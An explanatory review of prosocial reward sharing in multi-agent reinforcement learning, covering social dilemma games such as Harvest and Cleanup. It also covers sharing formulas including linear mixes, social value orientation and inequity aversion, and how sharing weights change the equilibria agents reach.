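# Prosocial reward sharing among reinforcement-learning agents and its effects on equilibria

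## What reward sharing is and the games it is meant to change

Reward sharing is a way of training several artificial agents together so that each agent's reward depends partly on how well the others do. It is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in one environment. Each agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Agents that learn only from their own rewards often end up behaving in ways that leave them all poorly off, just as fishing boats that each catch as much as possible can deplete the fish they all depend on. Reward sharing changes the rewards the agents learn from, and therefore the patterns of behaviour they can settle into.

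### Agents that learn side by side

The usual formal setting is a Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In most games in this field, each agent sees only part of the state, typically a window of pixels around its position.

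A policy is an agent's rule for acting: for every observation, it gives a probability for each available action. Training searches for the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of the agent's rewards,

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The base reward is what the environment itself pays. The training reward is whatever number reaches the learning algorithm, and for a selfish agent the two are the same.

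V depends on what the other agents do, and they are learning too. The simplest response is independent learning, in which each agent ignores this and runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm, treating the other agents as part of its environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained their agents this way in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, accepting that each agent's environment would keep changing as the others learned.

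A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, point out that if all agents learn independently and settle on deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria, and the one the agents reach need not be a good one. Whether an agent gains by switching strategies depends on its reward, so a designer who changes the rewards can remove a bad equilibrium or make a good one easier to reach from a random start.

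### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent may gain by defecting, even though all are better off if everyone cooperates. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

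If their partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore dominant (better whatever the partner does), and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each player then gets 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. The pair's total is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one defects, and 2 when both defect.

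Much of the reinforcement-learning literature sets the lone defector's payoff at 4, including work by Leibo and colleagues and by Willis, Du and colleagues (2023). This version is milder because defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, whereas with a payoff of 5 it gains 2 against a cooperator. A threshold calculated for one version therefore does not carry over to the other.

Leibo and colleagues give conditions for a two-player game of this kind to count as a dilemma. Each player must get a higher payoff from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection or from cooperating alone. Two cooperators must also have a higher combined payoff than a defector and the cooperator it exploits. Finally, players must have a reason to defect. This can be greed (exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it), fear (defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when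 the other player defects), or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the Stag Hunt, the only motive for not cooperating is fear that the partner won't. Each of two hunters chooses between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging for something small but certain. Hunting together and foraging apart are both equilibria. Hunting together is best for both, but a hunter who doubts the partner enough will forage. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that sharing reward widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together.

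In Chicken, the only motive for defecting is greed. Two drivers head towards each other, and a driver does best by holding course while the other swerves. If neither swerves, both get the worst outcome in the game. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the game's two pure equilibria (those without randomised choices), in which one driver yields and the other does not. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields.

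Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma requires every act of cooperation to raise the group's total reward, whatever the others do. The definition that Hughes and colleagues use for larger groups lacks this requirement, so it includes games in which the group does best when some members defect. Willis and colleagues regard those games as a dilemma mixed with a coordination problem, because the players must also settle who cooperates.

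### Harvest and Cleanup

In a matrix game, cooperation is a single choice. Leibo and colleagues objected that real cooperation extends over time, comes in degrees, and has to be learned as a whole policy. They proposed the sequential social dilemma, a Markov game in which policies can be classified as cooperative or defecting, and the average payoffs when those policies play each other satisfy the inequalities above. Two such games, Harvest and Cleanup, have become the standard tests. Both are grid worlds in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

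In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the chance per time step that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples are within two steps of it: zero with none, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. An agent that strips a patch takes all its apples at once, but the whole group then loses the patch until the episode ends after 1,000 steps, so agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked.

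Harvest descends from the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). In that game, independently learning agents wandered about and collected plenty of apples for roughly the first 900 episodes, but their returns fell as they became better at harvesting. At the low point, they gathered fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and the stock ran out about 500 steps into the episode. Returns later recovered, but only because the agents learned to hit one another with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, which left fewer agents harvesting.

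Cleanup turns the problem round, because cooperation there is work. Apples grow in an orchard, waste collects in a separate river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly the apples grow. Above a certain level none grow at all, and each episode starts just past that level. Somebody must leave the orchard and clean, while anyone who stays behind collects the apples that the cleaning produces. (Anyone rebuilding the game should know that the appendix of Hughes and colleagues gives the apple probability as 0.125 times the river's saturation with waste. That runs opposite to their own description, in which growth falls as waste rises.)

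Hughes and colleagues ran both games with five agents. Each agent could fine another, which took 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the reward of the agent imposing the fine. To check that the games are dilemmas, they drew Schelling diagrams, which plot what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of other cooperators. Nobody can derive the cooperating and defecting policies for such games on paper, so they trained them in altered environments. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward, a form of reward sharing, to get them to cooperate.

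The dilemma is severe in Cleanup. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of selfish agents whose average collective return (the sum of all agents' base rewards) ended at about −10, so fines outweighed any reward from apples. It is doubtful that Cleanup passes the stricter test of Willis and colleagues, because two of the five agents did most of the cleaning in the successful groups of Hughes and colleagues, and the group would probably gain nothing if all five left the orchard to clean.

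Two games with similar names are easily confused. McKee and colleagues use HarvestPatch, which arranges the apples in separate patches, so the temptation is to eat the last apple in a patch. Peysakhovich and Lerer's "Harvest" is a different game, in which two agents decide whether to pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures and gives both of them 2 points. This makes it a kind of Stag Hunt.

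### The basic formula

Reward sharing replaces each agent's base reward with a mixture:

training reward = (1 − α) × own base reward + α × the others' mean base reward.

The sharing weight α runs from 0, for a selfish agent, to 1, for an agent that ignores its own reward. With two agents, α = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally. With n agents, equal weighting requires α = (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 in a five-agent game of Cleanup, and every agent then learns from the group's average reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer, who wrote the formula for two agents, tested only 0 and 0.5. They went no higher because an agent with α above 0.5 may learn to make sacrifices that reduce the pair's total reward. Up to 0.5, an agent will give up reward only when its partner gains more than the agent loses.

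In the Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 0.5 for both players, each player still receives 3 under mutual cooperation and 1 under mutual defection, but when only one defects, both receive 2.5. Each player now does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2.5) or defects (2.5 instead of 1), even though the environment's rewards have not changed.

Unlike a selfish learner, an agent using the formula needs to know the other agents' rewards. Hughes and colleagues note that the collective reward may be unavailable in realistic settings, for instance because of privacy.

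### From interdependence theory to reinforcement learning

Social psychologists had a version of this idea long before anyone trained agents with it. According to a later survey chapter, *Interdependence theory*, Thibaut and Kelley set out the theory of that name in 1959 and stated it more comprehensively in 1978. The theory covers how people depend on one another, including power, norms and cooperation, and offers an explanation of why people in economic games depart from game theory's predictions. In McKee and colleagues' account, players receive a *given matrix*, the payoffs set by the rules, and transform it according to their own preferences into an *effective matrix*, on which they act.

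Players with different motives can turn the same given matrix, here the Prisoner's Dilemma above, into different effective matrices. A pure altruist counts only the partner's payoffs. Cooperating then scores 3 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting scores 0 and 1, so the altruist cooperates. A competitive player who wants the largest lead subtracts the partner's payoff from its own. Cooperating then scores 0 against a cooperator and −5 against a defector, while defecting scores 5 and 0, so this player defects. In reinforcement learning, the base rewards correspond to the given matrix and the training rewards to the effective matrix, but the designer chooses the transformation.

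Peysakhovich and Lerer cite work from 2008 and 2011 that had already shaped rewards for learning agents in games. Current practice grew out of work in 2017, when Leibo and colleagues and then Perolat and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning to dilemmas played out in space and time, and Peysakhovich and Lerer used the formula above to make agents prosocial. In 2018 Hughes and colleagues transformed rewards differently, penalising gaps between an agent's reward and the others'. In 2020 McKee and colleagues drew on psychology to give each agent a social value orientation, a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others.

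### Caring about others' reward, or handing reward over

So far, the formula has described a change in what an agent cares about: the designer adds the others' rewards to the agent's signal, and no reward changes hands. Willis and colleagues interpret almost the same expression as a contract, in which each agent keeps a share s = 1 − α of its reward and transfers the rest to the others in equal parts. They chose this interpretation because they think work that builds in prosocial preferences often doesn't explain where the extra reward comes from, and because independent, self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt such preferences. A contract requires a currency that all parties value equally and some way to make the agreement binding.

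When every agent uses the same α, the two readings of reward sharing, as a contract or as a change in preferences, produce the same training rewards and therefore the same equilibria. They differ in what the agents actually receive. If one player in the worked example defects alone, both players have a training reward of 2.5. Under a contract, each also receives 2.5. If the designer has only changed their preferences, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives nothing, and an evaluator who reads only the training curves will miss this gap.

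When base rewards are unequal, full cooperation can divide the gains in different ways. Willis and colleagues give a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 for one player and three times those for the other, so that mutual cooperation earns them 3 and 9. The transfers that make cooperation dominant leave each player with 6. The collective return is 12 either way, but the richer player, who would get 3 under mutual defection, gains 3 from cooperating under the contract and would gain 6 if a change of preferences led both to cooperate without transfers.

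When only one agent shares, the two readings lead to opposite outcomes, because caring changes the incentives of the agent that shares, while a transfer changes those of the agent that receives it. Suppose one player in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game has α = 0.5 in the caring sense and its partner is selfish. The prosocial player cooperates and the partner defects, so the base rewards are 0 and 5. The training rewards add up to 7.5, which is 2.5 more than the environment gave. If the first player is instead selfish but bound by contract to transfer half of its reward, it still defects. Its partner now gets 2.5 by cooperating (half of the first player's 5) and 1.5 by defecting (its own 1 plus half of the first player's 1). The partner therefore cooperates, and each player ends with 2.5, compared with 1 without the contract.

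Published categories don't help much to distinguish the readings. Du and colleagues list contracts as a separate class, but their class of "other-regarding preferences" includes both agents that care about others' welfare and methods such as gifting, in which one agent alters the reward another receives. The readings can be distinguished by which reward an experiment adds up. When agents have altered preferences, each agent's gain is its base reward compared with what it would have earned among selfish agents. When agents sign a contract, each agent's gain is its reward after the transfers compared with what it would have had without signing.

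## Writing the shared reward

Several formulas let agents learn partly from one another's rewards. Some raise an agent's training reward whenever other agents gain, while those that reward an even division can lower it when other agents do well. The formulas usually take the other agents' base rewards as inputs, because training rewards defined in terms of one another would be circular.

### The others' mean or their sum

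The basic linear formula uses the mean of the other agents' rewards, but some designers use the total. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained two agents to divide a pool of items by exchanging offers and messages, and gave each prosocial agent the sum of both agents' rewards. The mean and the total are the same with two agents, since each has only one other agent's reward to count. Peysakhovich and Lerer noted that they had to choose between the two when they moved to a five-player game in which each player's effort reduces its own payoff and the lowest effort determines the benefit everyone receives.

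In a large group, an agent's own reward becomes a small part of the total if the others' rewards are summed rather than averaged. Suppose α = 0.5 and every agent earns 1. With the mean, the agent's own reward contributes 0.5 and the others' rewards contribute 0.5, whatever the group size. With the sum, the agent's own reward still contributes 0.5, but the others' rewards contribute 2 in a group of five and 50 in a group of 101. In the larger group, the agent's own reward makes up only about 1% of the total.

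This makes learning harder, because an agent judges its actions by the rewards that follow them. If the agents' rewards vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of 100 other agents' rewards has a standard deviation of 10, while their mean has a standard deviation of 0.1. When the rewards are summed, an agent can hardly detect the effect of picking an apple. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a related effect in teams of five agents playing a video game, where sharing less reward early in training made the learning updates less noisy.

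The mean, in turn, undervalues help to a single agent. Suppose an agent can give up 1 so that one other agent gains 3, a net gain of 2 for the group. In a pair with α = 0.5, the helper's training reward rises by 1 (−0.5 + 1.5). In a group of five, the others' mean rises by only 0.75, so the helper's training reward falls by 0.125 and it learns not to help. With the sum, the helper's training reward would still rise by 1. The mean no longer has this weakness when the benefit reaches everyone, as it roughly does when an agent cleans the river in Cleanup.

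Both versions can express the same preferences. For five agents, the mean version with α = 0.8 and the sum version with α = 0.5 each give every agent equal weight. The choice matters when the group size changes but α doesn't. The mean then keeps the same balance between an agent and the rest of the group as a whole, while the sum keeps the same balance between an agent and each other individual. The mean is usually the safer default for experiments that vary the number of agents, provided that the designer raises α when agents need to help one another individually.

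The sum also produces larger numbers, which can disrupt a learning algorithm whose other terms have a fixed size, such as a bonus for trying varied actions. Cao and colleagues used such a bonus and scaled rewards to between 0 and 1, dividing the prosocial reward by the largest total the pair could have reached.

Published versions of the linear formula differ in small ways that change what a given setting means. The Dota 2 agents' "team spirit" parameter, τ, mixed each agent's own reward with the mean of all five agents' rewards, including its own. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses an altruism level, λ. With n agents, the game is zero-sum if every agent has λ = −1 and fully cooperative if every agent has λ = n − 1. Those two values fit a formula that adds λ times the mean of the other agents' rewards to an agent's full reward.

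Designers should also check whether the environment already gives some rewards to everyone. In Dota 2, some rewards went to the whole team and others to a single player. At full team spirit, the team rewards counted for five times as much in total as the individual ones.

### Social value orientation as two weights

Social value orientation (SVO), the psychologists' measure of how someone weighs their own outcome against others', is an angle φ. At 0° a person counts only their own outcome, at 45° both equally, and at 90° only the others'. The direct translation into a training reward is

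training reward = cos φ × own base reward + sin φ × the others' mean base reward.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, introduced this version for agents that would play with people, and noted that it resembles a model of human preferences that Griesinger and Livingston published in 1973. Geometrically, the agent's own reward and the others' mean reward are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. A line runs from the origin at angle φ, and a perpendicular runs from the point to that line. The training reward is the distance along the line from the origin to the foot of the perpendicular.

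Between 0° and 90°, the formula represents the same preferences as the linear mix with α = sin φ / (sin φ + cos φ). The table gives three common settings for a group of five in each notation.

| Notation | Selfish | Equal weight on own reward and others' mean | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mix with mean, α | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Linear mix with sum, α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Altruism level, λ | 0 | 1 | 4 |
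| Team spirit, τ | 0 | 0.625 | 1 |
| SVO, φ | 0° | 45° | 76° |

The weights in the SVO version do not add up to 1. At 45° they add up to 1.41, so a prosocial agent trains on larger numbers than a selfish one. But the angle can easily be extended below zero, where an agent gains from others' losses. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) gave one agent an angle of −15° to make it mildly competitive. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies the same two weights to costs that players try to reduce. It generally keeps the angle between −90° and 90°, since a player outside that range would try to increase its own cost.

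McKee, Bai and Fiske tested the formula in Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. Collecting any coin gives a player a reward of 1, but taking a coin of the partner's colour reduces the partner's reward by 2. At 45°, collecting a coin of its own colour adds 0.71 to an agent's training reward, and taking one of the partner's colour subtracts 0.71. Below about 27°, an agent still gains by taking the partner's coins.

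The results fit this arithmetic. Agents at 0° took coins of both colours throughout training, and their collective return stayed near zero. Agents at 45° learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave their partner's coins alone, and their collective return rose markedly. A weighted reward works well in Coins because the partner is harmed at the same moment the collector gains.

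### A target for how reward is divided

The first SVO agents in this line of work used a different formula. In 2020, McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target angle and penalised it for any departure from that target:

training reward = own base reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|,

observed angle = atan(others' mean base reward / own base reward).

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. The last two columns of the table give the training reward under each SVO formula at 45° for an agent that earns 4 while the others earn a mean of 1, 4 or 8. The penalty uses w = 0.2 and angles in radians.

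| Own reward | Others' mean | Observed angle | Weighted sum | Angle penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 14° | 3.54 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 45° | 5.66 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 63° | 8.49 | 3.94 |

When the others' mean rises from 4 to 8, the weighted sum rises by 2.83, but the reward under the angle penalty falls. For a given reward of its own, an agent with a 45° target does best when the others get the same amount. It is therefore prosocial only while it is ahead, and once it falls behind, it gains from anything that reduces the others' rewards, including fining them if that takes little enough from its own reward.

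The two formulas also differ at the ends of the scale. At 90°, the weighted sum removes an agent's own reward, whereas the angle formula still counts it in full before subtracting the penalty. At 0°, the weighted sum gives an ordinary selfish agent, but the angle formula, taken literally, still subtracts a penalty. With rewards of 4 and 4, this penalty is 0.16, and it grows if the others' rewards rise. Setting w to 0 gives a selfish baseline under the angle formula.

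The angle formula measures how rewards are divided, regardless of their size. Rewards of 4 and 4 give the same angle as rewards of 400 and 400, so an agent's penalty does not shrink just because everyone is earning more. But the agent's own reward grows with the scale of the game, so the designer must tune w for each environment. McKee and colleagues tried several values of w on populations of 20 agents with a 90° target and chose those with the highest collective return, which were 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. They then used the same weights for mixed populations with other average angles, a choice that may have favoured populations with high targets.

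Anyone implementing the formula has to settle three details. The first is whether to measure angles in radians or degrees. With w = 0.2, a gap of 90° reduces the reward by 0.31 in radians and by 18 in degrees, while an apple adds 1. Radians seem more plausible. The second is how to handle the many steps on which agents earn nothing, which leave the ratio undefined or push the angle to an extreme. McKee and colleagues therefore smoothed rewards over time before computing the angle. The third is how to handle negative rewards, which fines make common early in training. The plain arctangent gives 45° for −4 and −4, just as it does for 4 and 4.

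Later papers often describe the 2020 agents as if they had used the weighted sum, although McKee, Bai and Fiske state that their own work replaced the penalty. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) lists the 2020 agents among those whose incentives rise with other agents' rewards, but at a 45° target this is true only of an agent that is ahead. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) credits the weighted form to the 2020 work. It also adds its SVO term to an agent's own reward instead of replacing that reward, so an agent with a nominal 45° target still weighs itself more heavily than the others. Results for "SVO agents" are therefore comparable only if the formulas match.

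### Penalties for being behind and for being ahead

Inequity aversion treats falling behind and pulling ahead separately. Hughes and colleagues took it from a model of human behaviour that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. Write a for the weight on being behind and b for the weight on being ahead (α and β in the original papers). Then

training reward = own reward − a × average shortfall − b × average lead.

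An agent's average shortfall is calculated by subtracting its own reward from each other agent's reward, counting negative differences as zero, and averaging over the other agents. Its average lead is calculated the same way with the two rewards swapped. Hughes and colleagues compared aversion to being behind with envy, and aversion to being ahead with guilt.

For an agent that is ahead of everyone, the formula reduces to (1 − b) × own reward + b × the others' mean, which is the linear mix with a sharing weight of b. For an agent behind everyone, it becomes (1 + a) × own reward − a × the others' mean, so the others' rewards get a negative weight. Of the values they tried, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. With both penalties at these values, an agent that earns 4 would train on 3.85 if every other agent earned 1, on 4 if they earned 4, and on −16 if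 they earned 8.

The inequity-aversion formula compares agents one by one, so it also captures differences that a mean hides. If an agent earns 4 and the two others earn 0 and 8, the others' mean is also 4 and the agent's observed angle is 45°. Inequity aversion still penalises the agent for earning less than one and more than the other.

Fehr and Schmidt's model covers games with a single decision. In Harvest or Cleanup, two agents that do equally well still pick their apples at different moments, and a comparison step by step would show large gaps that mean nothing. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared discounted running sums:

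running sum now = γλ × previous running sum + current reward,

where γ is the discount factor and λ is an extra decay setting between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the altruism level). Suppose γλ = 0.9. An apple then counts 1 when the agent picks it, 0.9 a step later and about 0.35 after ten steps, which adds up to 10 over time. If an agent stays ahead throughout, an extra apple costs it 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in penalties altogether. This is how a weight as small as 0.05 can change behaviour.

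The 2018 experiments compared groups of five inequity-averse agents with selfish agents that used the same learning algorithm, and tested each kind of aversion separately. The two dilemmas gave opposite results. In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead produced a large collective return, while aversion to being behind did not help. An agent averse to being ahead can quickly reduce its lead by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for others. Fining another agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

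In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. A single agent averse to being behind kept the apples from running out by fining those that took too many. The fines greatly reduced the group's collective return, so the return was a poor measure of how well the apples had lasted.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared. This supports their explanation that inequity aversion works as an early warning. A selfish agent has to connect an apple it picks now with a shortage hundreds of steps later, whereas an inequity-averse agent is penalized immediately.

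They acknowledged that agents averse to being ahead are easy to exploit, and that most of a group must share the aversion for it to work. Another limitation is that the running sum counts only past rewards. Mohamed and colleagues point out that an agent that has just cleaned the river therefore looks badly off, even though apples will soon grow for it. They add an estimate of each agent's future reward to its running sum, as part of a broader method for agents that cannot observe one another's rewards.

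### Joining altruism and fairness

Wei and colleagues also made the comparison look forward, and combined altruism and fairness in one formula. For two agents it is

training value = [s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other's^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here s is the retained share, and ρ ≤ 1 sets how strongly fairness counts. At ρ = 1 the formula is the ordinary linear mix. (Wei and colleagues write that fairness drops out at ρ = 0, but in their formula this happens at ρ = 1.) As ρ falls towards 0, the value approaches a weighted geometric mean of the two rewards, and as ρ approaches −∞, it approaches the smaller of the two.

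With s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the values used in Cleanup, an agent that earns 4 gets a value of 1.58 if the other agent earns 1, 4 if it earns 4, and 6.56 if it earns 8. The linear mix with the same s gives 1.9, 4 and 6.8. So, unlike with inequity aversion and the 45° angle penalty, an agent's value never falls because another has gained. The formula favors fairness most strongly when one agent earns nothing. If the other agent earns 0, the value falls to about 0.01, compared with 1.2 under the linear mix.

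Raising negative numbers to powers causes problems, so Wei and colleagues apply the formula to gains and losses separately and subtract the result for losses from the result for gains. With the same settings, a loss of 5 for each agent counts as 5, but a loss of 10 that falls entirely on the agent itself counts as only 0.02, and one that falls entirely on the other agent counts as 1.68. The formula therefore penalises an unevenly divided loss less than an evenly divided one, which is awkward in games with heavy fines.

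The inputs are returns, the sum of each agent's discounted rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. Wei and colleagues describe these as expected future rewards, but the learning rule uses the rewards that followed in the recorded episode. An agent that cleans now therefore gets credit for apples that either agent picks later. The linear mix gives the same weighted sum whether the designer mixes rewards or returns. The choice matters for a curved formula because, if applied to rewards at each step, it would give almost nothing on the many steps when only one agent picks an apple.

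Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning action failed half the time. The baselines were selfish agents, agents with a team reward, and inequity-averse agents. They ran each method ten times, with 50,000 episodes per run, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode. On both equality scales, 1 means an even split and 0 means that one agent has everything or does everything.

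| Method | Runs in which both cleaned | Collective reward per step | Equality of reward | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Team reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The team-reward agents did almost as much cleaning in total as the altruistic and fair ones, but a single agent did all of it. Their training reward would have been higher if both had cleaned, yet they did not learn to do so. The fairness term seems to have steered learning away from this one-sided arrangement.

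Two features of the experiment limit how far this result extends. One agent also cleaned in every selfish run, which suggests that two-player Cleanup is a milder dilemma than the five-player game, where selfish populations earned close to nothing. The advantage also shrank when the cleaning action always worked, with both agents cleaning in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for inequity aversion.

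Wei and colleagues separated the two preferences by varying one setting at a time. In Cleanup, lowering s from 0.9 to 0.1 increased the amount of cleaning, although at very low values one agent again did most of it. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 left the amount of cleaning about the same, but the agents divided both the cleaning and the apples more evenly.

Fairness had less effect in Harvest, where most methods already divided rewards evenly. Pairs with s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6 collected 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the team reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion, but each figure comes from a single random seed. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference, and even ρ = −10 did not fully prevent overharvesting. But lowering s removed the decline in two-agent runs, so the plain linear mix may be enough for dilemmas that require restraint.

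## Working out which equilibria a shared reward creates

A designer can often work out the effect of a given amount of sharing before training any agents. The designer writes the base rewards as a payoff matrix, replaces each entry with the training reward, and finds each agent's best reply to every action of the other. The cells in which both agents play a best reply are the pure equilibria. If there is more than one, the designer also has to estimate which one learning agents will reach, which depends on where they start.

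Replacing a player's payoff with a weighted sum of its own and the other player's is a much older idea than reinforcement learning. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) traces it to a work of the 1880s. The paper also shows that an action dominated in the original game may no longer be dominated once the players care about each other, so the best replies need to be checked again.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with both agents sharing

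When both agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 use the same sharing weight α, sharing changes only the cells in which exactly one agent defects. In the other cells, both agents receive the same reward, so mixing their rewards changes nothing. The table shows one agent's training reward.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5α |
| **Defect** | 5(1 − α) | 1 |

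Against a defector, cooperating is the better reply when 5α > 1, which means α > 0.2. Against a cooperator, it is the better reply when 3 > 5(1 − α), which means α > 0.4. Defection is therefore dominant when α is below 0.2, so sharing does not change how the agents should play. Cooperation is dominant when α is above 0.4.

Between 0.2 and 0.4, each agent's best reply is the opposite of what its partner does. At α = 0.3 the training rewards are:

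| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Defect** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

This game is Chicken. In both of its pure equilibria, one agent cooperates and the other free-rides. The collective return rises from 2 to 5, out of a possible 6, so a designer who watches only that total will see three-quarters of the possible improvement and miss that one agent gets nothing.

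A single expression covers all three ranges. If the partner cooperates with probability q, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting gains

5α − 1 − q

in training reward. A selfish agent loses 1 by cooperating with a defector and 2 by cooperating with a cooperator. Sharing adds 5α to both figures. For a general game, write T for the lone defector's payoff, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator's payoff. The gain from cooperating is then

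α(T − S) − (P − S) − q[(T − R) − (P − S)].

The term with q in it does not contain α, so sharing makes cooperation more attractive by the same amount whatever the partner does. The base rewards alone determine whether cooperation becomes more or less attractive as the partner cooperates more.

### Other payoffs, other games in between

Setting q to 0 gives the threshold against a defector, (P − S)/(T − S), and setting q to 1 gives the threshold against a cooperator, (T − R)/(T − S). Salahshour and Couzin (2025) derived both from the same linear mix in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*. Which threshold is lower depends on the payoffs, as three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma show.

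| T, R, P, S | Cooperation beats defection against a defector | Cooperation beats defection against a cooperator | Game between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | above α = 0.2 | above α = 0.4 | Chicken |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | above α = 0.25 | above α = 0.25 | none |
| 6, 5, 2, 0 | above α = 0.33 | above α = 0.17 | Stag Hunt |

Between the two thresholds, the game is Chicken if T + S is greater than R + P and a Stag Hunt if it is smaller. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, the change comes at R = 4. The biologist Marshall, in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, found the same split when modelling relatives, who have a genetic stake in each other's success. His model adds r times the relative's payoff to an individual's own. When the two relatives have distinct roles, his thresholds for the 5, 3, 1, 0 game are r = 1/4 and r = 2/3, which correspond to α = 0.2 and 0.4.

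In the 4, 3, 1, 0 version, the thresholds coincide because a player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives its partner 3, whatever the partner does. A public-goods game in which every contribution pays each member a fixed amount has a single threshold for the same reason. Anyone who tests a sharing scheme only on this common version will miss the range in which one agent free-rides.

In the 6, 5, 2, 0 version, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium from α = 0.17, but until α reaches 0.33 mutual defection is one too, and the agents may end up there. The claim that "sharing makes cooperation an equilibrium" can therefore mean that cooperation is one of several equilibria or the only one. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only when cooperation is dominant. Under a looser standard, it is enough that some pure equilibrium maximises the total reward.

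Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use the looser standard for agents that value the logarithm of each payoff, which favours even divisions. An agent's training reward is log(own payoff) + α log(other's payoff), and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at

α = (log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

Logarithms require positive payoffs, so a constant must be added to every cell of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. Adding 1 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium once the partner's weight reaches 0.23 of the total, compared with 0.4 in the linear mix. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium until the weight reaches 0.39, so between those two weights the game is a Stag Hunt. If 10 is added instead, cooperation becomes the better reply to a defector at 0.24 and to a cooperator at 0.35, and between those weights the game is Chicken again. The choice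 of constant therefore changes the kind of equilibrium that partial sharing creates in the logarithmic mix, though it has no effect in the linear mix.

### Which agent ends up cooperating

Besides its two one-sided equilibria, the game at α = 0.3 has a mixed equilibrium in which both agents cooperate half the time. Agents that learn separately won't stay there. If one cooperates slightly more than half the time, its partner gains by defecting more often, which makes cooperation more attractive to the first agent. If the two agents follow the same learning rule without noise, the one that starts out more likely to cooperate ends up always cooperating, and the other free-rides. In a game played over many steps, each agent may also wait for the other to cooperate.

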